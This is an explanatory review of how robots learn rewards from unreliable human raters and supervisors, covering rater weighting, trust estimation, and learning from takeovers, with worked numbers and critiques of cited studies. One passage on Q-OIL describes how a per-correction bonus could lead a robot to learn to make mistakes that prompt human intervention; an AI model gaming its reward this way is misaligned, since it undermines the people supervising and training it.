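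No robot will have a perfect model of its rater, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right result. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give two answers for learning from demonstrations. The negative one is a theorem about tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any model of the person, there can be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation but whose goals the robot gets badly wrong. The proof constructs such a person by changing behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

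Their positive theorem states that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between model and person)

Improving the model then steadily lowers the limit on the error. The theorem requires that a single reward function fits the data best, which was not the case for the extremely short-sighted people that Ghosal and colleagues simulated. It also requires strong log-concavity, whose strength is the constant c. Roughly, this means that once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise must not make it attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this requirement.

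Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee can be too loose to use. For example, in a grid world with five moves and rewards of at most one point, a person might value a reward one step later at 0.8 of its present worth while the robot assumes 0.9. Hong and colleagues' formula for this bias caps the divergence at 50, which limits the squared error to 100/c. If the unknown part of the reward is a number between 0 and 1, the squared error cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem helps only if c is above 100.

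Their experiments are more encouraging than the numbers in the theorem. Ten people steered a simulated lunar lander towards a pad whose position the robot had to infer. Many misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled flights and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. They then changed the robot's model of the pilot in steps, from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model improved, with no sudden failures. But the robot had only one number to learn, and pooling the flights averaged out the differences between the ten pilots.

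## Models that treat raters as different people

A robot that pools feedback from all raters learns from an average that may not match any of them. A heterogeneity-aware model represents each rater separately, with their own reliability, scale or goal. The right choice among these depends on how the raters differ.

Suppose four people in a care home rate a robot that carries trays along a corridor. Ines watches closely. Jonas keeps looking at his phone and often presses the wrong button, so the robot should rely less on his ratings. Karim watches as closely as Ines but never gives more than 6 out of 10, so the robot should adjust for his scale, as STEADY and R4 do in different ways. Lena uses a walking frame and wants the robot to stay two metres away from her, while the others are content with one. Her ratings are accurate and she uses the scale in the usual way, so the robot has to learn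 a separate goal for her, because giving her ratings less weight or rescaling them would not make it keep the distance she wants.

### Weighing raters without an answer key

An engineer who knew the right verdict on every clip could simply count each rater's mistakes. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described what to do without such a key, for the case of several doctors who assess the same patients. Their procedure estimates the raters' accuracy and the right answers together. A simplified version for good-or-bad ratings has four steps:

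1. Take the majority verdict on each clip as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of clips on which the rater's verdict matches the provisional answer.
3. Work out a new answer for each clip, with more weight for the more accurate raters. This answer is a probability that the clip is good.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

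The full procedure gives each rater separate error rates for good and bad clips, so it can represent someone who approves bad clips but never rejects good ones.

The weight in step 3 follows from the rules of probability. Let p be a rater's accuracy. If good and bad clips are equally common and raters err independently, a "good" verdict multiplies the odds that the clip is good by p / (1 − p), and a "bad" verdict divides them by the same number. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each verdict counts as a vote with the weight

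w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a rater who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. If the 90 per cent rater calls a clip good and two 60 per cent raters call it bad, the weighted votes favour good by 1.39, which means an 80 per cent probability that the clip is good. A simple majority vote would have labelled the clip bad. It would take six of the 60 per cent raters to outvote the 90 per cent rater.

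A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right only 30 per cent of the time gets −0.85, so that rater's "bad" is evidence that the clip is good, as strong as a "good" from a rater who is right 70 per cent of the time.

Accuracy can emerge from verdicts alone because accurate raters agree with one another more often. If two raters have accuracies p and q and err independently, the share of clips on which they agree, a, satisfies

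2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The 90 per cent rater agrees with each 60 per cent rater on 58 per cent of clips, and the two 60 per cent raters agree with each other on 52 per cent. These three agreement rates are enough to recover all three accuracies. If p is the best rater's accuracy, (2p − 1)² is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04, or 0.64, which gives p = 0.9.

The same agreement figures would arise if the three raters were right 10, 40 and 40 per cent of the time. The verdicts alone can't rule this out, so the engineer has to assume that most raters do better than chance. The estimate also requires many shared clips when raters are weak. Distinguishing 52 per cent agreement from the 50 per cent expected from random guessing takes about 2,500 clips.

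Errors that raters share are a greater danger. If a badly placed camera misleads most of them, the model gives them high weights because they agree with one another, and gives a low weight to the one person who saw what happened because that person disagrees with them.

### When a different goal counts as an error

Dawid and Skene's procedure assumes that every clip has one right answer. Suppose seven people share a house with a robot. Four want it to take the wide path around the sofa, and three want the short path. Each presses the wrong button 5 per cent of the time. Half the clips they rate show the robot taking one of the paths, and the other half show it carrying a drink, which everyone agrees it shouldn't spill.

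The procedure starts from the majority vote and soon settles on the wide path as the right answer. By that standard, the four people who prefer the wide path are right 95 per cent of the time. The three who prefer the short path are right on 95 per cent of the drink clips but only 5 per cent of the path clips, which averages to 50 per cent and gives them a weight of zero. The procedure therefore treats three attentive people as if they were guessing at random, and ignores their answers even on spills.

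If all the clips showed a choice of path, these three people would have an estimated accuracy of 5 per cent and a weight of −2.94. Each of their votes for the short path would then count as a vote for the wide one.

Pooling does not get them the short path either. If the seven people compared the two paths directly, about 56 per cent of their answers would favour the wide path. The standard model would give the wide path a reward about 0.26 points higher, and a robot that always maximises reward would take it every time. But an engineer who saw such a small gap would at least know that opinion was almost evenly divided, whereas the household looks nearly unanimous once the procedure has reweighted the votes.

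Showing some clips twice would reveal that the three people are not careless, because they would repeat their verdict on about 90 per cent of the path clips. People answering at random would do so on half.

A safer design estimates each person's accuracy only from clips whose outcome the engineer can check, such as a spill. It then learns each person's preferred path separately. The robot can satisfy both groups if it knows whom it is serving. If all seven people are in the room, accuracy estimates can't determine which path is fair, so the household has to decide.

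### A rationality coefficient for each rater

A single accuracy figure is also misleading for raters who happen to get hard comparisons. The standard model of comparisons can avoid this if each rater k has their own rationality coefficient, b_k, instead of the shared b.

Suppose Ines and Karim are equally careful and both have a coefficient of 1. Ines compares attempts that differ by four points and picks the better one 98 per cent of the time, while Karim compares attempts that differ by half a point and is right 62 per cent of the time. A model that gave each rater a single accuracy figure would give Ines's vote eight times the weight of Karim's. Their coefficients are equal because the model that uses them already accounts for the size of the gap between attempts.

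When two attempts differ by d points of reward, the log-odds that rater k picks the better one are b_k × d, where b_k is the rater's coefficient. One vote from a rater with a coefficient of 3 therefore balances six opposing votes from raters with a coefficient of 0.5, whatever the value of d.

Comparisons that put two raters on the same reward scale can show that one rater's choices follow the reward twice as sharply as the other's, but even these comparisons cannot determine the absolute size of the coefficients.

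### Learning whom to trust, ignore or reverse

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) lets the coefficient fall below zero and calls it a trust parameter. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL, starts every rater with a trust of 0.01, then adjusts the reward model and the trust parameters together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

If a rater's choices fit the reward model's current ranking, the adjustment raises that rater's trust score. If they contradict the ranking, the score falls and can become negative. When it is negative, the method reverses each of the rater's choices. Random choices raise the score about as often as they lower it, so it stays near zero.

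When the researchers used this rule on its own, trust could grow without limit and the reward model stopped learning properly. They therefore squeeze each trust value into the range from −1 to 1 and divide all of them by the largest absolute value. They also give raters whose trust is close to zero less influence on training.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the choices determine the trust parameters if the comparisons connect all the clips in one network, and if shared comparisons between clips of unequal reward connect all the raters whose trust is not zero. For example, if Ines prefers clip B to clip A and Jonas prefers clip C to clip B, C may be the best clip, or it may be worse than B because Jonas answers in reverse. If Jonas had also compared A with B, his answer and Ines's would show whether they judge in the same direction.

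Even under these conditions, reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The method therefore needs more than the raters' choices to distinguish good raters from those whose choices are reversed. It starts with a small positive trust value, which biases it toward treating raters as reliable. This works if most of them are.

The researchers' experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions, because no two raters judged the same pair of clips. Instead, the reward model connected the raters' judgments, since a neural network tends to give similar clips similar rewards. That connection would be weaker if one rater saw only the kitchen and another only the stairs.

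All the raters in the experiments were simulated. In the main tests, three of the four were reliable, and the fourth either answered at random or reversed every answer. With the rater that reversed its answers, TriTrust-PBRL learned to sweep an object into a target almost as well as a program trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE, a standard preference-learning method, failed. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL beat the rival methods but did worse than the program trained on the true reward.

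Its advantage was much smaller when the fourth teacher answered at random. For much of the training in the sweeping task, it performed about as well as the program from *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which looks for suspicious labels regardless of who gave them. In the running task, all the preference-learning methods performed about equally well.

Another test used five teachers and a simulated walker that can score at most 1,000 points. The table shows the walker's final score for different mixtures of teachers and different total numbers of comparisons.

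| Reliable teachers | Random teachers | Reversed teachers | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 891 | 924 | 938 | 943 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 853 | 835 | 931 | 951 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 660 | 574 | 948 | 954 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 65 | 112 | 945 | 954 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 381 | 272 | 314 | 942 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 197 | 197 | 829 | 66 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 36 | 28 | 17 | 14 |

With three reliable and two reversed teachers, the walker failed after 1,000 comparisons and succeeded after 5,000. If the teachers shared the work equally, 200 answers from each were too few and 1,000 were enough. Few studies collect 1,000 answers from each person.

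More feedback did not always help. With two reliable teachers, two random and one reversed, the score fell from 829 after 5,000 comparisons to 66 after 10,000, even though reliable teachers outnumbered the reversed one. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward model can lead the robot to collect less useful behaviour for later comparisons.

The simulated teachers were also easier to tell apart than most people would be. A real group is more likely to contain people who are right 90, 75 and 60 per cent of the time than someone who reverses every answer. A rater can still reverse every answer, for instance by thinking the question asks for the worse attempt.

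Hosseini and colleagues argue that differing preferences are usually not a concern in robotics because robots' goals are more standardised than language models' goals. That is reasonable for opening a door, but not for a household robot choosing a path around the sofa. If the three people in the example above judged only paths, this method could give them negative trust and train the robot to do the opposite of what they wanted.

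### Does one wrong label in ten break a learner?

Hosseini and colleagues motivate their work by claiming that standard methods "fail catastrophically" when only 10 per cent of labels are corrupted. They cite Cheng and colleagues, who make the milder claim that this share of errors can "dramatically degrade" performance. Cheng and colleagues in turn rely on *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which tested two learners with several kinds of simulated teacher, including one that gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time.

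Lee and colleagues concluded only that the learners "often suffer from poor performance" when teachers can give wrong labels. They based this on both the 10 per cent case and a teacher whose answers followed the standard model with a rationality coefficient of 1.

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, PEBBLE still pressed a button in 93.1 per cent of attempts when 10 per cent of labels were wrong, so their measurements do not support a general collapse at that error rate. When 30 per cent were wrong, its success rate fell to 22.0 per cent, even with twice as many labels. On a harder task, hammering a screw into a wall, PEBBLE succeeded only 37 per cent of the time with perfect labels, so wrong labels cannot be the only reason for poor results on that task.

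RIME handles errors one label at a time. It sets aside labels that fit the reward model's predictions badly, and it reverses a label if the reward model gives the rater's answer a probability below one in a thousand. With 30 per cent of labels wrong, RIME trained a policy that pressed the button in 80.0 per cent of attempts. Judging labels individually suits raters who make occasional mistakes, but it doesn't use what the program could learn from each rater's record.

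RIME also learned from five students with no background in robotics, who compared a simulated one-legged robot's attempts at backflips. Almost 40 per cent of their answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written by hand. Even so, a robot trained with RIME on 100 comparisons did several backflips in a row, and RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

This success makes it unlikely that the students' errors were random reversals. If each answer had a 40 per cent chance of being reversed, 100 answers would carry about as much information on close comparisons as four correct ones. Most of the contradictions probably involved attempts that were almost equally good. Some may not have been errors, since the researchers told the students only that the robot should do backflips, and the students may have had their own ideas of a good one.

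### One reward model per person, then a vote

Earlier work tried to handle disagreement without tracking individual raters. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2024), Wanqi Xue and colleagues used a network that compresses behaviour into a list of numbers, which gives its position in a "latent space". They trained the network to keep these positions close to a fixed distribution so that contradictory labels would affect the reward model less. They also combined several reward models based on how confident each one was. This approach makes a shared reward more stable, but it does not produce different results for people with different goals. Cheng and colleagues estimate that it needed about 100 times as many preference labels as RIME's experiments.

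*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) trains a separate reward model for each person, then combines the models. It uses recorded feedback from 50 people who watched a program learn three video games: bowling, searching for treasure, and hide-and-seek. Each person rated the program continuously from −1 to 1, for five minutes in bowling and ten minutes in each of the other games.

Their method first deals with drifting standards and different scales by turning ratings into comparisons. It takes ten consecutive ratings from one person, covering about five seconds, and compares every pair. The behaviour with the higher rating wins, but ratings that differ by less than 5 per cent of the total range count as a tie. If a person became stricter over ten minutes, this would hardly affect the comparisons, because their standards would change little within five seconds.

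The 45 pairs produced by ten ratings are not independent judgements. As the five-second window moves along the recording, each rating is paired with the nine before it and the nine after it, so one mistaken rating can corrupt 18 pairs.

The second stage combines the 50 reward models. Each model votes, with equal weight, on which of two pieces of behaviour is better. If 35 votes go to A and 15 to B, the comparison gets a label of 0.7 in favour of A. Ji and Chen then train a final reward model on these labels. The program keeps learning from this model after people stop giving feedback, for 15 minutes in the bowling game and 50 minutes in the others.

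With feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, the individual reward models trained better players than GUIDE, an earlier method that predicts the ratings directly. With all 50 people, the individual models did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game. The combined model did best in all three games. In the treasure game and hide-and-seek, it also beat a reward function that experts had designed.

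Some of this improvement could come from having 50 people's data instead of one person's, so Ji and Chen also trained a single reward model on the pooled comparisons of the 15 high scorers. Pooling did better than voting in the bowling game but worse in the two more complex games. Voting also worked better when labels recorded the size of the majority rather than only the winner. Keeping raters separate therefore helped on some tasks, but all of them were virtual games with no physical robot.

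The voting records suggest that reliability weights would have added little. The 15 people with the highest test scores made up 30 per cent of the group, and their models cast 30 to 31 per cent of the winning votes in each game. The models of the 15 people with the lowest scores cast 29 to 30 per cent. Both groups' models therefore voted with the majority almost equally often, so weighting people by agreement would have given the two groups nearly equal weights.

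Equal voting also suits these games because the players have a clear objective. In the house with the sofa, a vote of four to three for the wide path would give it a label of 0.57. The label would show that opinion was divided, but the robot would still learn one policy for everyone.

### Predicting ratings from personal traits

A robot has no record from which to estimate a new rater's reliability. In *CHARM*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied whether a questionnaire could help. They offered snacks at a stand in the atrium of a university building and recruited 46 passers-by.

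The participants answered 28 questions about their trust in robots, experience with robots, education, teaching experience, teaching style and personality. The researchers left out age, gender and cultural background to avoid contributing to discrimination. Each participant then watched six attempts by a simulated robot, three at assembling a nut and three at preparing coffee. For each task, the robot was barely trained in one attempt, moderately trained in another and well trained in the third.

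The simulation paused after every 30 actions, and participants had five seconds to choose one of five faces, from "Very Dissatisfied" to "Very Satisfied". They gave 4,655 ratings, about 101 per person.

Fang and colleagues compared the ratings with a reward function learned from expert demonstrations. A rating counted as accurate if it and the reward were both negative, both neutral or both positive. On average, participants were accurate 51.8 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points, and the best participant reached 74.5 per cent. The ratings correlated with the learned reward at 0.56.

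Random guessing among the three classes would be right about a third of the time, so an accuracy of 51.8 per cent is better than chance. But it doesn't measure validity directly, because the learned reward favours behaviour that resembles the demonstrations and may undervalue a good movement that no expert showed. Some of the disagreement could come from errors in the reward function.

Accuracy correlated with experience with robots at 0.25 and with education at 0.16. Fang and colleagues consider anything above 0.1 notable, given that the ratings themselves correlated with the reward at only 0.56. But a person's traits stay the same across all their ratings, so the sample here is only 46 people, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.29 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Even a true correlation of 0.25 would account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

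The researchers then trained a neural network to predict each rating. Given only the learned reward, it predicted the exact mark on the five-point scale 32.6 per cent of the time. Adding the questionnaire answers raised this to 55.8 per cent. When the researchers dropped neutral ratings and classed the rest as positive or negative, adding the answers raised accuracy from 79.4 to 87.0 per cent.

These gains do not show that the traits themselves predict how a person will rate. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 90 per cent of the individual ratings to training and 10 per cent to testing, so on average the network trained on about 91 ratings from each person and was tested on about ten more from the same person. With 28 answers, almost every participant would have a unique profile, which the network could use to identify them. If one participant nearly always chose "Satisfied", the network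 could learn to link that profile with "Satisfied" without learning how robot experience or personality affects other people's ratings.

One way to check whether the traits contribute to the gain is to replace each person's questionnaire answers with an arbitrary identification number. If the gain stays the same, the traits contributed nothing. Testing the network on participants whose ratings were all held out of training would show whether the questionnaire helps with new people.

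The comparison also lacks a simple baseline that always predicts the most common rating. Fang and colleagues compared their network with random guessing, which is right 20 per cent of the time on a five-point scale and 50 per cent on a two-point scale. Because the ratings were unevenly distributed, the simple baseline would do better than random guessing. It might even have beaten the network that used only the reward, because the researchers had trained their networks to give extra weight to rare ratings.

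With the traits added, the network explained 2 per cent of the variation in how long people took to respond, down from 19 per cent without them. This suggests that the extra inputs made it easier for the network to fit noise.

The study provides evidence that people rate differently from one another but fairly consistently within a session. If the questionnaire mainly identified the rater, knowing who was rating raised the network's accuracy on the five-point scale by 23 percentage points. That could help a household robot that gets feedback from the same owner every day. But better predictions of someone's ratings do not necessarily lead to better behaviour, because a network that perfectly imitated a careless rater would reproduce their mistakes. Nobody trained a robot on the network's predictions to test this.

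### When it pays to tell raters apart

The possible gain from weighting raters depends on how much their reliability varies. In a close comparison, a flip rate of e shrinks a rater's average lean towards the better attempt by a factor of m = 1 − 2e. If everyone shares the same goal and gives the same number of labels, pooling needs

average of m² / (average of m)²

times as many labels as ideal weighting does.

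| Group of raters | Labels needed by pooling, relative to ideal weighting |
|---|---|
| Half flip 20% of answers, half flip 30% | 1.04 |
| Half flip 10%, half flip 40% | 1.36 |
| Three never flip, one answers at random | 1.33 |
| Three never flip, one always reverses | 4.00 |

This fits Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, where modelling trust helped much more against a reversed teacher than against a random one. With flip rates of 20 and 30 per cent, even knowing each rater's reliability exactly would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 4 per cent. Errors in estimating it could easily outweigh this reduction.

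Such errors are common when each person gives few labels. Suppose a rater is right 60 per cent of the time, and an engineer checks ten of that rater's answers against a correct key. The chance that fewer than five are right is about one in six, and the log-odds formula would then give a useful rater a negative weight and reverse the rater's answers. The chance that at least eight are right is also about one in six, and the rater would then get more than three times the proper weight. With 100 checked answers, the chance of a negative weight falls to about 2 per cent. Without a correct key, the estimates are even less certain.

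A compromise is to start from the group's average and move towards each rater's own record as labels accumulate. For example, an engineer could treat the group's average accuracy as 20 extra answers from each rater. If the average is 75 per cent and a new rater gets four of ten answers right, the estimate is (4 + 15) / 30, or 63 per cent, and the rater's weight stays positive. If the rater gets 40 of 100 right, the estimate falls to 46 per cent and the weight becomes slightly negative. The same approach can apply to goals, with a robot starting from what most people want and adjusting as it learns about its owner.

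Having raters judge some of the same clips matters as much as the number of labels. If Jonas rates only the night shift and Ines only the day shift, his lower marks could mean that he is stricter or that the robot drives worse in the dark. Giving both of them some of the same clips would help separate these explanations, but it would leave less time to label new clips.

The differences between raters have to last long enough for the robot to use them. In the button study, most workers' average marks shifted within a single sitting, so a scale or weight learned from the first hundred clips might be wrong for the next hundred. A single trust value also cannot represent a rater whose reliability depends on the situation. Hosseini and colleagues point out that a rater may judge very different attempts well but struggle to compare similar ones near the end of a task. Separate values for each task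 stage would fit such a rater better, but each value would be estimated from fewer labels.

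## Feedback given while robots do real work

Most of the raters described so far judged recordings and could take their time. A person who supervises a working robot has to judge each movement as it happens and may have only a moment to stop it. The robot then learns from what the person did and from the movements the person allowed.

Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, trained robot arms in this way with a method called CEILing (Corrective and Evaluative Interactive Learning). The arm first learns from ten demonstrations. It then attempts the task on its own, choosing a new action 20 times a second, while a person watches with a gamepad. The program labels every action as good unless the person does something. If the arm drifts off course in a way the person can fix, the person steers it, and the program stores the steered actions with extra weight.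 If the person can't fix it, they press a button, and the program ignores everything the arm does until they press it again. Meanwhile the program keeps updating the policy from the stored actions by minimising

−q × log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in situation s. The label q is 1 for good actions, 0 for ignored ones and usually a larger number for steered ones. An action with a positive label becomes more probable, and an action labelled 0 has no effect.

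Errors can enter throughout this loop. The person can judge only what the arm tries, so a bad habit that appears once in fifty attempts may get no feedback all day. The person may look away or misjudge the gap between the gripper and a plug. Pressing the button half a second late leaves ten bad actions labelled as good, and forgetting to press it again throws good ones away. Steering with a gamepad can also be clumsy.

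CEILing magnifies some of these errors when it weights the stored actions. It weights each steered action by the ratio of unsteered to steered actions collected so far. If people have steered 15 per cent of the time, the weight is 85/15, or about 5.7, so a second of clumsy steering counts as much as nearly six seconds of overlooked faults. Once the program updates the policy, these errors also change how the arm behaves in its next attempts, which the person then judges.

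### What silence implies

Learning methods differ in what they do with actions that nobody corrected. HG-DAgger (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019) discards them and learns only from the person's corrections. Intervention Weighted Regression (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) keeps them all as examples of good behaviour. CEILing keeps them unless the person presses the button.

Chisari and colleagues compared these methods with 12 people, who had five minutes to practise before they trained a simulated arm. Five people worked on each task. The table shows how often the trained arm succeeded.

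| Simulated task | Discard uncorrected actions (HG-DAgger) | Keep them all (Intervention Weighted Regression) | Keep them unless marked bad (CEILing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a microwave | 74% | 88% | 92% |
| Pushing a button | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Lifting the lid off a saucepan | 71% | 80% | 91% |
| Unplugging a charger | 66% | 81% | 90% |

Keeping the uncorrected actions raised success by 9 to 15 percentage points, so the absence of a correction was useful feedback. Giving people a button to withdraw their approval added another 2 to 11 points. With so few people, the smaller gains could be due to chance, but the gain was largest on the saucepan and charger tasks, where people used the button most. Chisari and colleagues also found that less skilled users benefited most from the button, because they more often ran into faults they could not steer out of.

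The button was a poor substitute for steering, however. Arms trained with the button alone succeeded in 81, 41, 42 and 32 per cent of attempts on the four tasks, not far above the 78, 25, 28 and 20 per cent from the ten demonstrations. Chisari and colleagues attribute this partly to small errors in when people pressed the button. They also report that success depended on the quality of a person's feedback rather than the number of corrections.

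On a physical arm, CEILing had success rates of 98 per cent for reaching a target, 78 per cent for pushing a box, 98 per cent for picking up a cube and 80 per cent for pulling a plug. Each policy trained for 100 attempts, which took at most 41 minutes. Keeping every uncorrected action gave 90 per cent for reaching, 78 per cent for pushing, 86 per cent for picking up and 78 per cent for pulling, so the button made a clear difference only for reaching and picking up.

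The people in the simulated study had nothing to do but watch, but a supervisor at work may be too busy to step in. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık treats silence as approval only when the person is present and able to intervene. He also argues that a robot should model why people take over instead of penalizing every takeover equally.

Korkmaz and Bıyık built such a model in *MILE* (2025). In their example, a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person who waits to see what happens will be too late, so the decision depends on what the person expects the robot to do. In simplified form, the probability of a takeover is

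P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) − c)

Q is again the total future reward from an action. The person would choose a and expects the robot to choose a′. The effort of stepping in is c, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the sum in brackets is zero. The person therefore tends to step in only if their own action is better than the expected one by more than c.

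The same formula gives the evidence from a supervisor taking over or staying silent. Suppose the supervisor correctly predicts each of a robot's moves, half of which are as good as the supervisor's own and half three points worse.

| Supervisor | Chance the move was bad, after a takeover | Chance the move was fine, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive, c = 1 | 86% | 97% |
| Cautious, c = 0 | 67% | 99.7% |
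| Reluctant, c = 3 | 99.7% | 67% |
| c = 1, but watching half the time | 86% | 64% |

A cautious supervisor interrupts many good moves, so the robot should learn little from each takeover. When a supervisor is reluctant to step in, a takeover is strong evidence that the move was bad, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the move was good. A supervisor who watches half the time takes over half as often. Each takeover is as informative as before, but the lack of one is weaker evidence. A long period without takeovers doesn't fix this, because the supervisor may have left the room.

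A robot has to estimate the supervisor's habits along with the task. MILE trains two models together, one of the policy the person wants and one of what the person expects the robot to do. The two models can give different explanations for the same takeover. If someone takes over because they wrongly expect the robot to hit the jar, the robot's planned move may have been fine.

### When people actually step in

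In MILE, the chance of a takeover depends on the robot's current situation. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people react to a longer stretch of behaviour. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks. The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with a value function that estimates how promising each situation is. They used the policies and the value function to grade about 40,000 steps of human control.

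Just before a takeover, the robot's actions were about as good, relative to the best available action, as at other times. But the value of the situation had usually stopped rising or begun to fall. People stepped in because the robot wasn't making progress. A method that penalises only the last moment before a takeover may therefore penalise an ordinary action and miss the one that got the robot stuck.

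Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple simulated supervisor. It measures progress as the current value minus the value k steps ago, and takes over with one probability if progress is below a threshold and another if it isn't. They ranked six learning methods by how well each did with this supervisor, and the order exactly matched the ranking from tests with real people. A simulated supervisor that reacted to single bad actions matched the human-test ranking less closely. But the tests with real people covered only four people and two tasks, and the researchers had tuned k and the threshold on human data, so the exact match probably makes the model look better than it is.

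People also respond to how the robot's movement looks. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), a model that used several features of the robot's motion predicted the timing of corrections better than one that used a single measure of how good the motion was. Participants seemed to pay more attention to whether the robot was moving efficiently and in the right direction than to its distance from the goal.

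The timing of people's corrections did little to help the robot infer the details of what they wanted. Participants often waited until the end of the task, when they took hold of the robot close to where they wanted it to go. The place where they grasped it already revealed the goal, and the timing could add little because the movement was nearly over. Such late corrections, which Wang and colleagues also saw with their weaker robot, do more harm if the program treats a lack of correction as approval.

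### Corrections as hints

When a person takes over, they also produce new movements, which need to be good if the robot is going to copy them. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people's corrections were worse than both the reference policy's actions and the demonstrations people had given separately. Taking over a robot that is already stuck may be harder than starting from the beginning.

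Some corrections were also sound but incompatible with the robot's way of doing the task. The trained policy often chose a different action than a person had in the same situation, even though both usually completed the task. For instance, a person might grasp an object from the left while the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. A robot that copies such corrections has to learn both methods and may switch between them.

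Earlier systems handled corrections in different ways. Sirius, from *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023), imitates both the robot's own behaviour and the person's corrections, but weights them differently. HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), adds the corrections to the experience from which the robot learns by trial and error. HIL-SERL assumes little about the quality of the corrections, so the robot has to learn how good they are from the task's reward.

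Q-OIL adds a small bonus to the reward for each action a person takes while correcting the robot. The bonus leads the robot to explore the places people steered it to, but it can still settle on its own solution if that earns more of the task's reward. The danger is that learning programs also give an action credit for the rewards that follow it. If the bonus is 0.5 and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its value, the mistake that made the person step in would gain 0.45 in estimated value, and the robot would learn to make mistakes that prompt a correction.

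Q-OIL avoids this with two value estimates. The first is trained only on the task's reward. The second adds the bonus for the current action but takes all future value from the first, so the bonus never reaches the mistake before the takeover. The bonus also loses influence as people intervene less, because corrected actions make up a shrinking share of the stored data. In simulation, success stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but large bonuses made training fail when there was only one value estimate.

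Four people then trained simulated robots on two tasks with each of six methods. Q-OIL performed best and needed the fewest interventions, while HIL-SERL did not learn within the step limit. That limit matters because Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that HIL-SERL has achieved strong results on real robots.

One person supervised a physical robot arm as it learned to put a pen in a bowl, undo a shirt button and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of the rival methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a two-armed robot that already had general training. That robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 test attempts, but never succeeded when trained with the bonus set to zero. It poured coffee beans from a test tube successfully in 70 per cent of attempts with the bonus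 and 30 per cent without it, though each figure comes from only ten attempts.

The study measured the quality of several people's corrections in simulation, which few such studies do. But the results on the three single-arm tasks depend on one operator, so they do not show that Q-OIL works despite differences between people.

### Espresso, laundry and expert operators

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has applied takeovers to longer jobs. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model learned to make espresso on a commercial machine, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. In the training method, RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), people give demonstrations and judge whether each attempt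 succeeded, and expert operators take over by remote control during some attempts.

The verdicts train a value function. Each time step subtracts one point, and a failed attempt subtracts many more at the end, so the value function learns to predict how far the robot is from success. RECAP then calculates each action's advantage, which is how much better things went after it than the value function had predicted. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold get a positive label, and the rest get a negative one. The policy trains on both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the policy receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

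This design does not have to treat silence as approval. If the robot fumbles with the coffee holder for ten seconds before anyone steps in, the predicted time to success grows, and the fumbling can get negative labels. This makes the verdict on each attempt more important. An espresso attempt can last 200 seconds, and the robot sends 50 commands a second, so one wrong verdict gives up to 10,000 time steps the wrong training target. Other attempts will dilute an occasional wrong verdict, but they won't correct for a person who regularly passes badly made coffee.

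RECAP labels all of the operators' corrections positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable on the assumption that experts always give good corrections. But they concede that taking over from the robot disrupts the task, that even experts vary in the quality of their interventions, and that corrections do little for finer points such as speed. They rely on corrections mainly to get the robot out of large mistakes, and on the robot's own attempts for the rest.

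The assumption would be riskier with operators like the participants in the *Q-OIL* study. An engineer could test it by using the value function to compute the average advantage of each operator's corrections. RECAP does not measure an operator's reliability, but it guards against errors building up over time by starting each round of training from the original general model rather than from the latest version.

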